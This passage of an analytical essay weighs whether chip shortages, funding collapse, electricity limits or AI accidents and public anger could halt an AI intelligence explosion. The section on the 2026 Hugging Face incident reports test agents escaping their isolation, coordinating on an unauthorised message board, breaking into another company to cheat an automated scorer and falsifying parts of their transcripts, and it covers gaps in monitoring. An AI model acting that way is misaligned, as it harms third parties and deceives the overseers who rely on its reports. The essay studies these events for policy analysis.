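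Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running, and their owners expect chips to last about five or six years. Computing power would stop growing, but algorithms could keep improving. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms have been worth about another threefold, for a combined increase of 12 to 15 times. If chips stopped arriving and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at very roughly 40 to 45 per cent of its usual speed (ln 3 divided by ln 12 or ln 15). Each year without new chips would delay AI development by about seven months.

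On this basis, a six-month blockade followed by six months of restarting factories would delay developers by about seven months. If a war destroyed TSMC's factories in Taiwan when developers had two years of work left at their previous pace, they would still finish within five years without any new chips, provided algorithms kept improving. That would be a delay of at most three years.

The delay could be longer if algorithms improve only because laboratories keep getting more compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only at ever larger scale. Without new chips, capability would then rise to a ceiling and stay there, and a war could delay progress by the full three to ten years that replacing the factories might take. The delay could also be shorter, because AI researchers could speed up work on algorithms and because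 the calculation leaves out chips from Samsung, Intel, TSMC's American factories and China's own industry, which is growing partly because of US export controls. A reasonable range for the delay from a destructive war is about two to ten years.

The Iran war of 2026 tested, on a small scale, how well the industry copes with such shocks. In March, Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Iranian attacks also halted gas production in Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's helium, a by-product of natural gas that chip factories use to cool silicon wafers. Taiwan had also been buying around a third of its liquefied gas from Qatar. Customers in the Gulf lost cloud services and helium prices jumped, but frontier development continued, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models later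 in the year. Most frontier training takes place outside the Gulf and helium has other producers, but Taiwan's chip factories have no comparable substitute.

### Could the money run out?

Chips are scarce partly because a few companies are spending so much on them. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon (about $220 billion), Alphabet (up to $205 billion), Microsoft (about $170 billion) and Meta (up to $145 billion). Together they plan to spend as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Those four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

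Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for long. If the four companies' total kept rising 1.8-fold a year, it would exceed the output of the entire world economy in about nine years. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, growth in compute will have to slow to nearer the rate at which chips improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this possible slowdown "running out of GDP". It would slow AI development gradually, over a decade or so, and leave developers with vastly more chips than they have now.

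A sudden collapse in funding could come much sooner. In its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. A company that spends its own profits can cut back if AI disappoints, but one that has borrowed has to repay its lenders even if its data centres earn nothing.

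Anthropic's finances depend on continued growth. Fortune reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the figure a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Its future spending commitments are more worrying. They total about $895 billion, or some 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue grew 47 per cent on the previous quarter, and at that pace the commitments would soon look manageable. If growth stopped, Anthropic could not meet them without a great deal of new money from investors.

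### What a crash would stop

A crash would stop companies from buying new chips and starting new data centres, but the ones they already had would keep running. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, cost around $30,000 when it was new. It draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and the rest of the server, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about $1,000 a year. Even a bankrupt owner's creditors would rather rent the chip out cheaply than leave it idle. If commercial demand fell, researchers who still had funding might find compute easier to get.

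Something similar happened after the telecommunications crash of 2000 to 2002. Investors lost fortunes on fibre-optic cable, but the cable stayed in the ground and later carried cheap internet traffic. Chips would stay useful for less time, since they are outdated in about five years, while cable can last for decades. A slump that stopped all chip purchases for three years would delay progress by a little under two years, using the same arithmetic as for Taiwan. A ten-year slump would be far more serious, because most of today's chips would have worn out or become obsolete by the end.

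AI has been through two long funding slumps, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that the field had failed to deliver on its promises, and Britain cut its support for all but a handful of universities. American military funders also cut back in the 1970s. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that followed rules taken from human specialists. But the market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Each slump lasted between five and ten years.

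Research continued through both AI winters because it was cheap. In 1989, during the second, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. Later image-recognition systems built on that work. Frontier research now costs billions of dollars a year, so a loss of funding would hurt it more. But AI had few paying customers when the winters came, whereas Anthropic alone now takes in $17 billion a quarter. Governments that see AI as a military asset might also buy failing laboratories and their chips.

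A lack of money could permanently block an intelligence explosion only if investors and governments everywhere refused to fund the work even as it got cheaper. The last AI winter suggests that is unlikely. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained the network that started the present boom on two gaming graphics cards in his bedroom.

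## Could electricity supply hold it back?

Krizhevsky's two graphics cards ran off an ordinary wall socket. A large AI data centre can draw a gigawatt, which Epoch AI estimates is about as much as a million American homes use. The more immediate problem for developers in 2026 is how soon a utility can deliver electricity to a particular site, rather than the world's total energy supplies, which Chalmers expected to last for many generations of AI+.

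### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that by November 2026 the IEA's projection was about 1,000 TWh. Averaged over a year, data centres drew about 55 gigawatts (GW) in 2025 and would draw about 114 GW in 2030 under the later projection. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres accounted for about 1.7 per cent.

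AI accounts for roughly a third of the electricity data centres use. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of slides for the IEA, shows consumption tripling between 2025 and 2030 at data centres built for AI and rising 40 per cent at the others. For total consumption to go from 485 to 950 TWh, the AI centres must have used about 170 TWh in 2025, an average of 19 GW. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a higher figure, about 30 GW, but that is the most the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025, not their average over a year of fast growth.

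The world as a whole has enough electricity for AI. Data centres will need about 100 TWh more each year until 2030, and the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that output from renewables alone will grow by ten times as much. But a new solar farm doesn't help a data centre in another country, and demand is very concentrated. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that just 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 GW, comparable to the demand of Great Britain.

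### What delays a new site

A data centre developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers there work out whether the grid could carry the new load on the hottest afternoon of the year with one important line out of service, and what they would have to build if it could not. Applicants wait in a queue for this study. Many apply in several places to build a single project, so the engineers spend time studying data centres that will never exist and must revise their results when someone drops out. By late 2025 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 200 GW of large new loads, over twice the highest demand its grid had ever met.

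New power stations also have to wait for grid connections. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* quotes an IEA estimate that more than 2,500 GW of projects, including renewables, storage and data centres, are stuck in connection queues worldwide. The IEA thinks better use of existing lines and changes in regulation could make room for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of these projects.

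After the study, the developer needs transformers to lower the voltage from transmission lines to a level the site's equipment can use, and manufacturers build the biggest ones to order. If the region also needs new generation, the usual choice in the United States is gas, but three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and orders for them rose 70 per cent in 2025. The developer also needs building permits and, for turbines, air-quality permits, and some communities refuse to have a data centre. The waits below are approximate and vary a good deal by location.

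| What a large site may need | Rough wait in a rich country |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 1 to 7 years |
| New transmission line | 4 years or more |
| Large transformer | 2 to 4 years |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 6 years |
| Building and air-quality permits | Several months to 2 years |

These waits overlap. A developer that orders its transformers and turbines before the connection study is finished waits only for the slowest item, and the richest companies order equipment before choosing a site. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. These projects managed to find power, so their speed is weak evidence about the average applicant. OpenAI's Stargate programme should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026. Still, an intelligence explosion could start with a single developer, so the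 fastest projects are a better guide here than the typical ones.

### Ways round the grid

The most popular way to avoid the queue is to generate electricity on site. Kauf counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centres. Only about a fifth of them have started clearing land or building, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site without a grid connection has to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand by itself, so it needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses, at a time when turbines are scarce. Some developers use small turbines, piston engines or fuel cells, which cost more to run but arrive sooner.

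Developers can afford the extra cost because electricity is a small part of what they spend. Over a five-year life, an H100 chip costs about six times as much to buy as to power. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only 14 per cent, while leaving a chip idle for a year wastes a fifth of its purchase price. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people thought. These figures support their view on price, but developers can't get a turbine by paying more if the factory has already sold its output for the next four years.

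Data centres could also use the grid when it has power to spare. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of their equipment is partly idle the rest of the time. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated that American grids could accept 76 GW of new load without exceeding the peaks they already plan for, if the new users gave up 0.25 per cent of their maximum annual consumption, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks on particular lines, so the real figure is probably lower. Training runs suit this arrangement fairly well because engineers can save their progress and resume later. The IEA recommends faster connections for data centres that agree to cut back on request.

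Batteries make such agreements easier to keep. They also smooth out sudden swings in demand, a problem peculiar to AI. Thousands of chips start and stop work together, so a site's demand can change by more than half its rated capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

Developers can also split a training run among sites that each have some power available. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI worked out how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, although they expect developers to build sites of several gigawatts before doing this. Developers also have plenty of room to move away from crowded areas. Of the 21 big AI sites that Kauf counts as being built in America, all but two lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city with 100,000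 or more inhabitants.

### China, the Gulf and orbit

Some countries can build power stations much faster than others. China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States about 50 GW. Kitson reports that by 2030 coal should supply nearly half the electricity for China's AI data centres, and natural gas about 60 per cent for American ones. But China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Abundant electricity lets Chinese developers use less efficient chips, but it can't make up for having too few chips.

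The Gulf states have gas, sunshine and money, and can buy American chips when the US government allows it. The United Arab Emirates has planned a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia plans a 1.5 GW campus at Neom, but the first 300 MW are reportedly due in 2028, according to an Epoch AI data set. Building in the Gulf therefore doesn't avoid delay, and the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres have shown that it also carries a risk of attack. In April 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the growth of computing power.

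A few companies want to avoid the Earth's grids by putting data centres in space, where solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight. Google plans to launch two test satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027, and SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The difficulties are weight and heat. If each kilogram of satellite supported 100 watts of computing, a 1 GW system would weigh 10,000 tonnes and take about a hundred flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket at its planned capacity. It would also need about a square kilometre of radiators, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Google's researchers thought launches might become cheap enough by the mid-2030s, so orbital data centres are unlikely to relieve an electricity shortage in the next few years.

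### How fast the need for power grows

Suppose a developer uses 1 GW today, its demand for computation grows fourfold a year, and its chips do 1.4 times as much computation per watt each year as the year before. The power it needs then grows by a factor of 4/1.4, or about 2.9, each year, reaching about 8 GW after two years and 23 GW after three.

Measured growth is slower. Since 2024, according to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten (2.3-fold). Dividing one growth rate by the other gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4-fold a year, which matches what Epoch AI has measured for leading AI chips.

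| What grows | Growth per year | 1 GW becomes, after 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: compute fourfold, efficiency 1.4-fold | 2.9-fold | 8 GW | 23 GW |
| Power capacity of the largest site, since 2024 | 2.3-fold | 5.3 GW | 12 GW |
| Power for the largest training runs, historical trend | 2.2-fold | 4.8 GW | 11 GW |
| All AI-focused data centres, IEA projection to 2030 | 1.25-fold | 1.6 GW | 1.9 GW |

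*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, forecasts how much power the largest AI training runs will need. These runs drew more than 100 megawatts in 2025, and Epoch AI expects them to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. Companies have already announced data centres large enough for the lower figure. Epoch AI is unsure that the upper figure is feasible, and the forecast does not model how much power utilities can supply. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that AI data centres worldwide will have more than 100 GW of capacity by 2030, about half of it in the United States.

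The growth rates in the table cannot all continue for long. A 1 GW site that kept growing 2.3-fold a year would need 28 GW after four years, more than a quarter of that 100 GW. The largest sites can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a bigger share of it, but eventually they can grow only as fast as the total does.

The IEA's projection implies a considerable slowdown. If power for AI grows 1.25-fold a year and efficiency grows 1.4-fold, computation can grow about 1.75-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold now. Suppose training compute also grew 1.75-fold a year, instead of four- to fivefold, and better algorithms continued to be worth another threefold. By the rough arithmetic used for a blockade of Taiwan, AI would then progress at 60 to 65 per cent of its usual speed, and two years of work would take a little over three. A leading developer might lose less time by outbidding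 others for chips and power, or more if algorithms improve only when compute for experiments grows quickly. The IEA's projection also reflects shortages of memory and chip packaging, so the grid would account for only part of the delay.

### Better software needs little new power

All these figures assume that progress comes from running more chips. If it comes from better software on existing ones, a developer's electricity use hardly changes. A data centre that draws 1 GW running one generation of AI researchers will draw about the same running the next. According to the IEA, better software and hardware have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could run ten times as many tasks of the same kind next year on the power it has now. In practice, though, people tend to use newer systems for harder tasks, and an agent can use hundreds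 or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple chatbot.

In Tom Davidson's scenario, a year of software improvements has the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. To get that increase by adding today's chips, a developer that starts with 1 GW would need 100,000 GW, about 30 times the world's average electricity consumption. Grid limits therefore rule out a one-year explosion that depends on adding hardware, but they would barely affect one that depends on software, provided that software can keep improving without more compute for experiments.

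Even a software explosion would need the existing electricity supply. An energy crisis could interrupt that supply, but data centres use so little of the world's electricity that most countries could keep them running if they wanted to. In 2026, war in the Middle East raised the cost of generation and some regions adopted emergency conservation measures, but the IEA still forecast that world electricity demand would rise 3.6 per cent that year, faster than in 2025.

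A process that depends on new hardware can go no faster than people, or eventually robots, can build factories, power stations and transmission lines. AI systems might speed this up by designing better chips or managing grids better, but concrete would still need time to set and foundries would still have to cast turbine blades. If each generation of AI needed three years of new construction, ten generations would take thirty years. Chalmers's "within decades" allows for a process that slow. Even if computation grew only 1.75-fold a year, it would increase about 270-fold in a decade.

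### Could energy ever be a permanent ceiling?

Chalmers accepts that neither speed nor intelligence can grow without end in a universe with finite energy, but he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is the best evidence that intelligence at our level needs little energy. The 55 GW that data centres drew on average in 2025 would power about 2.8 billion brains. No one knows how much energy a superintelligence would need, but engineers have much room to improve on present machines.

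The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would be using more than 200,000 times the minimum. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased none could in principle use even less, though nobody has built a practical one.

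Ordinary chip technology will reach its own limits much earlier. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than they were then. If efficiency improved 1.4-fold a year, that would take about 16 years. After that, every increase in computation would need a matching increase in power unless engineers switched to a different kind of hardware.

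Waste heat would limit how much power people could use on Earth, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. If fusion or nuclear reactors supplied 1,000 terawatts, the heat would average about 2 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. That is close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. A rough ceiling of 1,000 terawatts would allow about 300 times the world's present electricity consumption.

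If AI's power capacity kept rising 2.3-fold a year from 30 GW, it would use up that room, reaching 1,000 terawatts, in between twelve and thirteen years, so today's rate of growth has to end within that time. But if chips also kept improving at their present rate, the world would by then have about two million times as much AI computation as at the start. Energy could keep an intelligence explosion from ever reaching AI++ only if superintelligence needed more computation than this even with the best possible software. Machines in space could use more power, since their waste heat would not warm the Earth and the Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives.

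## Do AI accidents and public anger lead to halts?

A shortage of chips or electricity can hold AI developers back even if everyone wants them to continue, but a deliberate halt needs people who want one and have the power to impose it. Some of those who worry about AI expect such people to emerge in response to a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to cause alarm but not to cripple civilisation.

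For a warning shot to stop frontier research, six things have to happen:

1. An AI system causes harm.
2. Somebody notices.
3. People blame AI for it.
4. The public demands action.
5. Someone with the power to act does so.
6. The action reaches research on the most capable systems, and not only products.

Any step from an accident to a halt can fail. The first serious accident may come too late, or do so much damage that nobody can learn from it. A developer may overlook an accident inside its own computers or keep quiet about it. People may blame a careless employee, or a criminal who misused the system. Their anger may fade, or a government may decide that falling behind a rival is too risky.

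In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. But Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, expanded, and research on large AI models continued.

Suppose an accident has happened and each of the five remaining links has a 70 per cent chance of holding. The chance of a halt is then 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Ten such accidents would give an 84 per cent chance of at least one halt if their outcomes were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. After nine accidents without a halt, the public might be used to them and ignore the tenth, or it might have run out of patience.

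### The Hugging Face incident

The best test so far of whether AI accidents lead to halts came in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well several of its models could break into software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data.

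METR sent two staff to investigate, together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack in order to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Defense One (2026) reports that Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving.

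The second link, noticing, nearly failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. One internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how important those signs were. OpenAI resumed testing, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and on 21 July the company told the public that its agents were responsible. It had not run its usual monitoring on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

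Future accidents may be harder to notice. The investigators evaluated transcripts of what each agent thought and did, and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them. The investigators also spent only six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week in July, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material.

The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, but they did not affect OpenAI's customers. The attack did not improve the agents' test scores. OpenAI nonetheless called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

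### What followed, and what the incident caused

The incident clearly caused OpenAI's first response. The company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It later paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never paused any AI development over safety before.

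The cause of the training pause is less clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Astra took no part in the July attack. Fortune notes that OpenAI's safety policy already committed it to pausing if a model reached that level, so the company might have paused in August without any accident. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

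OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a second time after a smaller incident in September, when another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed in October, after OpenAI had moved it into what *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by the company, describes as offline environments. These pauses all fell within about three months. By December a later version of Astra was among the strongest models on sale to the public.

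Other developers did not follow OpenAI's example. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, recounts that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed security incidents that summer. But Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In February, five months before the attack, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to stop training if its models became more capable than it could control.

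*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in response to the incident, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions on 10 September and called it reckless that testing had continued after staff detected the behaviour. On the same day Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models' risks. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes Hawley's proposed remedy as legal liability: "if you break it, you pay for it". A campaign group also sued OpenAI over the attack, but it asked the court only to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. Such measures would make accidents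 more expensive but would not stop research.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would go further. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes the bill along with Congress's record on technology. In 2024, a bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, and Congress did little about it. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly.

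The incident may have had little to do with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he resigned because both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. That race was under way long before July. His resignation may help explain when the senators acted, though. Hawley wrote seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility but two days after Coxon's announcement, and Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that Hawley cited recent warnings of existential risk to support his inquiry. The METR investigation, published two weeks earlier, is another possible trigger.

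The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is also a doubtful case. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the news site Axios later reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, which suggests a link to the July attack. But it also asked about privacy, and its inquiry began sometime in the summer, possibly before the attack. The FTC's powers concern unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is better placed to punish a company for misleading customers than to stop a training run.

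### What the public wants

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast before any of this happened. The figure was 59 per cent in a Fox News poll of voters in January (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and 71 per cent in an Economist/YouGov poll in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In that poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Differences in wording and sampling could explain the gaps between these polls, but the polls show no sign of a jump after July.

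Repeating the same question is a better test. Quinnipiac University asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53 per cent chose harm in September, little changed from March. But a question about daily life could easily miss a growing fear of rogue agents, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) did find a rise in concern in September.

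Fear of AI also competes with more immediate worries. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters shortly before the incident, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6 per cent ranked AI among their top two issues. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports for the polling group Navigator Research that 16 per cent of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress by September, up from 7 per cent in December, while 60 per cent named inflation and the cost of living.

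The answers also depend on the options pollsters offer. People can say AI is moving "too fast" without wanting a halt. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found a preference for slowing AI over stopping it. Blame, the third link in the chain, is also uncertain. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

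Even a clear public majority may not persuade a government to slow AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies had themselves called for a slowdown, but President Trump resisted one because he feared it would give China an advantage.

### Anger about data centres

The American protests that have stopped construction are mostly about electricity, water and land. In Navigator's polls, opposition to a data centre in the respondent's own community rose from 32 per cent in December to 58 per cent in September. The main worries were energy use and higher bills (44 per cent) and scarce water (38 per cent). Many people also fear for their jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. People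 can have all of these worries without believing that superintelligence is possible.

Local councils acted well before the Hugging Face incident. In August 2025 the city of St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a project near the wells that supply their water. In the same month Tucson, Arizona, turned down a large data centre because of its demand for water and power. The developer went ahead with the project outside the city limits, using a design that needed less water. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. In early 2026 legislators in New York proposed a three-year statewide moratorium.

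A ban on data centres slows the growth of computing power equally whether voters support it because of their electricity bills or because they fear extinction. But complaints about bills are much easier to settle. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the costs of its data centres, and Anthropic made a similar promise a month later. Such payments might satisfy neighbours worried about electricity prices, but they wouldn't address fears about superintelligence.

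A ban on building data centres, like a blockade of Taiwan, would leave existing sites running, so better algorithms could still bring progress. The ban would slow AI less than a blockade, because developers could still put better chips into their existing buildings.

### Nuclear power and gene therapy

Other technologies show that accidents can lead to long halts, even when few people die.

| Accident | What stopped | For how long | What carried on |
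|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Approval of new American reactors | 33 years | Work on many reactors already under construction |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Nuclear power in Italy | Since 1990 | Reactor building in France |
| Fukushima, 2011 | All of Japan's reactors | At least 4 years for nearly all, and over a decade for most | Reactor building in South Korea |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Nuclear power in Germany | Since 2023, after a 12-year phase-out | Nuclear power in France |
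| Fukushima, 2011 | Approval of new reactors in China | 19 months | Reactors already under construction |
| Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 1999 | Human trials at the institute responsible | Permanently | Its laboratory research, and trials elsewhere |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Some frontier training at OpenAI | Two weeks, then a second pause | Training at other companies |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, killed nobody, and it was only part of the reason for the 33-year halt. American utilities' orders had already fallen from 41 reactors in 1973 to two in 1978, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. After the accident, utilities still finished enough of the reactors they had started to more than double American nuclear output between 1979 and 1990.

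After Fukushima, world nuclear output fell by about 11 per cent between 2010 and 2012, then recovered to a record in 2024. Much of the recovery came from China, which had 13 working reactors at the time of the accident and now has more than 55. The three accidents had little effect on naval reactors, and the major nuclear powers kept building nuclear-powered submarines.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors injected him with a virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. He died four days later. Within about four months, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped human trials at the institute that ran the trial. In 2003 it suspended 27 other American gene therapy trials after children in a French trial developed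 leukaemia.

Gene therapy slowed but did not stop. Regulators worldwide had approved roughly 115 new trials in 1999, and they approved some 80 to 110 a year over the next five years. China licensed a gene therapy for cancer in 2003. The United States did not approve one for an inherited disease until 2017, but part of that delay was scientific, since the viruses used in the 1990s delivered genes poorly. James Wilson, who had led the institute, returned to research and helped find better viruses.

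American officials could stop work on nuclear power and gene therapy at once by withholding approval, because the law already required a licence to run a reactor and the FDA's permission to test a gene therapy on people. American AI developers need no licence to start a training run, so unless they stop voluntarily, a halt after an accident would probably require a new law or an unusually broad reading of an old one.

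Nuclear power was also fairly easy to replace, because utilities could burn coal or gas. Governments and companies that want the most capable AI have no comparable substitute.

A halt would also have to come quickly enough. Germany took 12 years to close its last reactors, which would be far too slow if AI+ were five years away, but the FDA's four months would be fast enough. A lethal AI accident in a country that already licensed frontier training could plausibly halt research there for years. Without a licensing system, the delays at OpenAI are a better guide to what a mild accident would do.

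### When accidents change little or speed things up

People can get used to accidents. Around 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, and hardly anyone proposes to ban cars. AI incidents could become as familiar, especially if each does limited damage. OpenAI's second pause is some evidence against this, since the company stopped training even though the September incident was smaller than the July one. But a company that has just been publicly embarrassed may react more strongly than it would a few years later.

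Developers are more likely to respond with a narrow fix. OpenAI separated its test environments from the internet, began training its agents to stop when a task is impossible, and extended its monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Even if a developer monitored everything it did, it could make up the loss in about eight weeks if its computing capacity grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity. The fixes may be good, but once they are in place, the developer has an argument for continuing.

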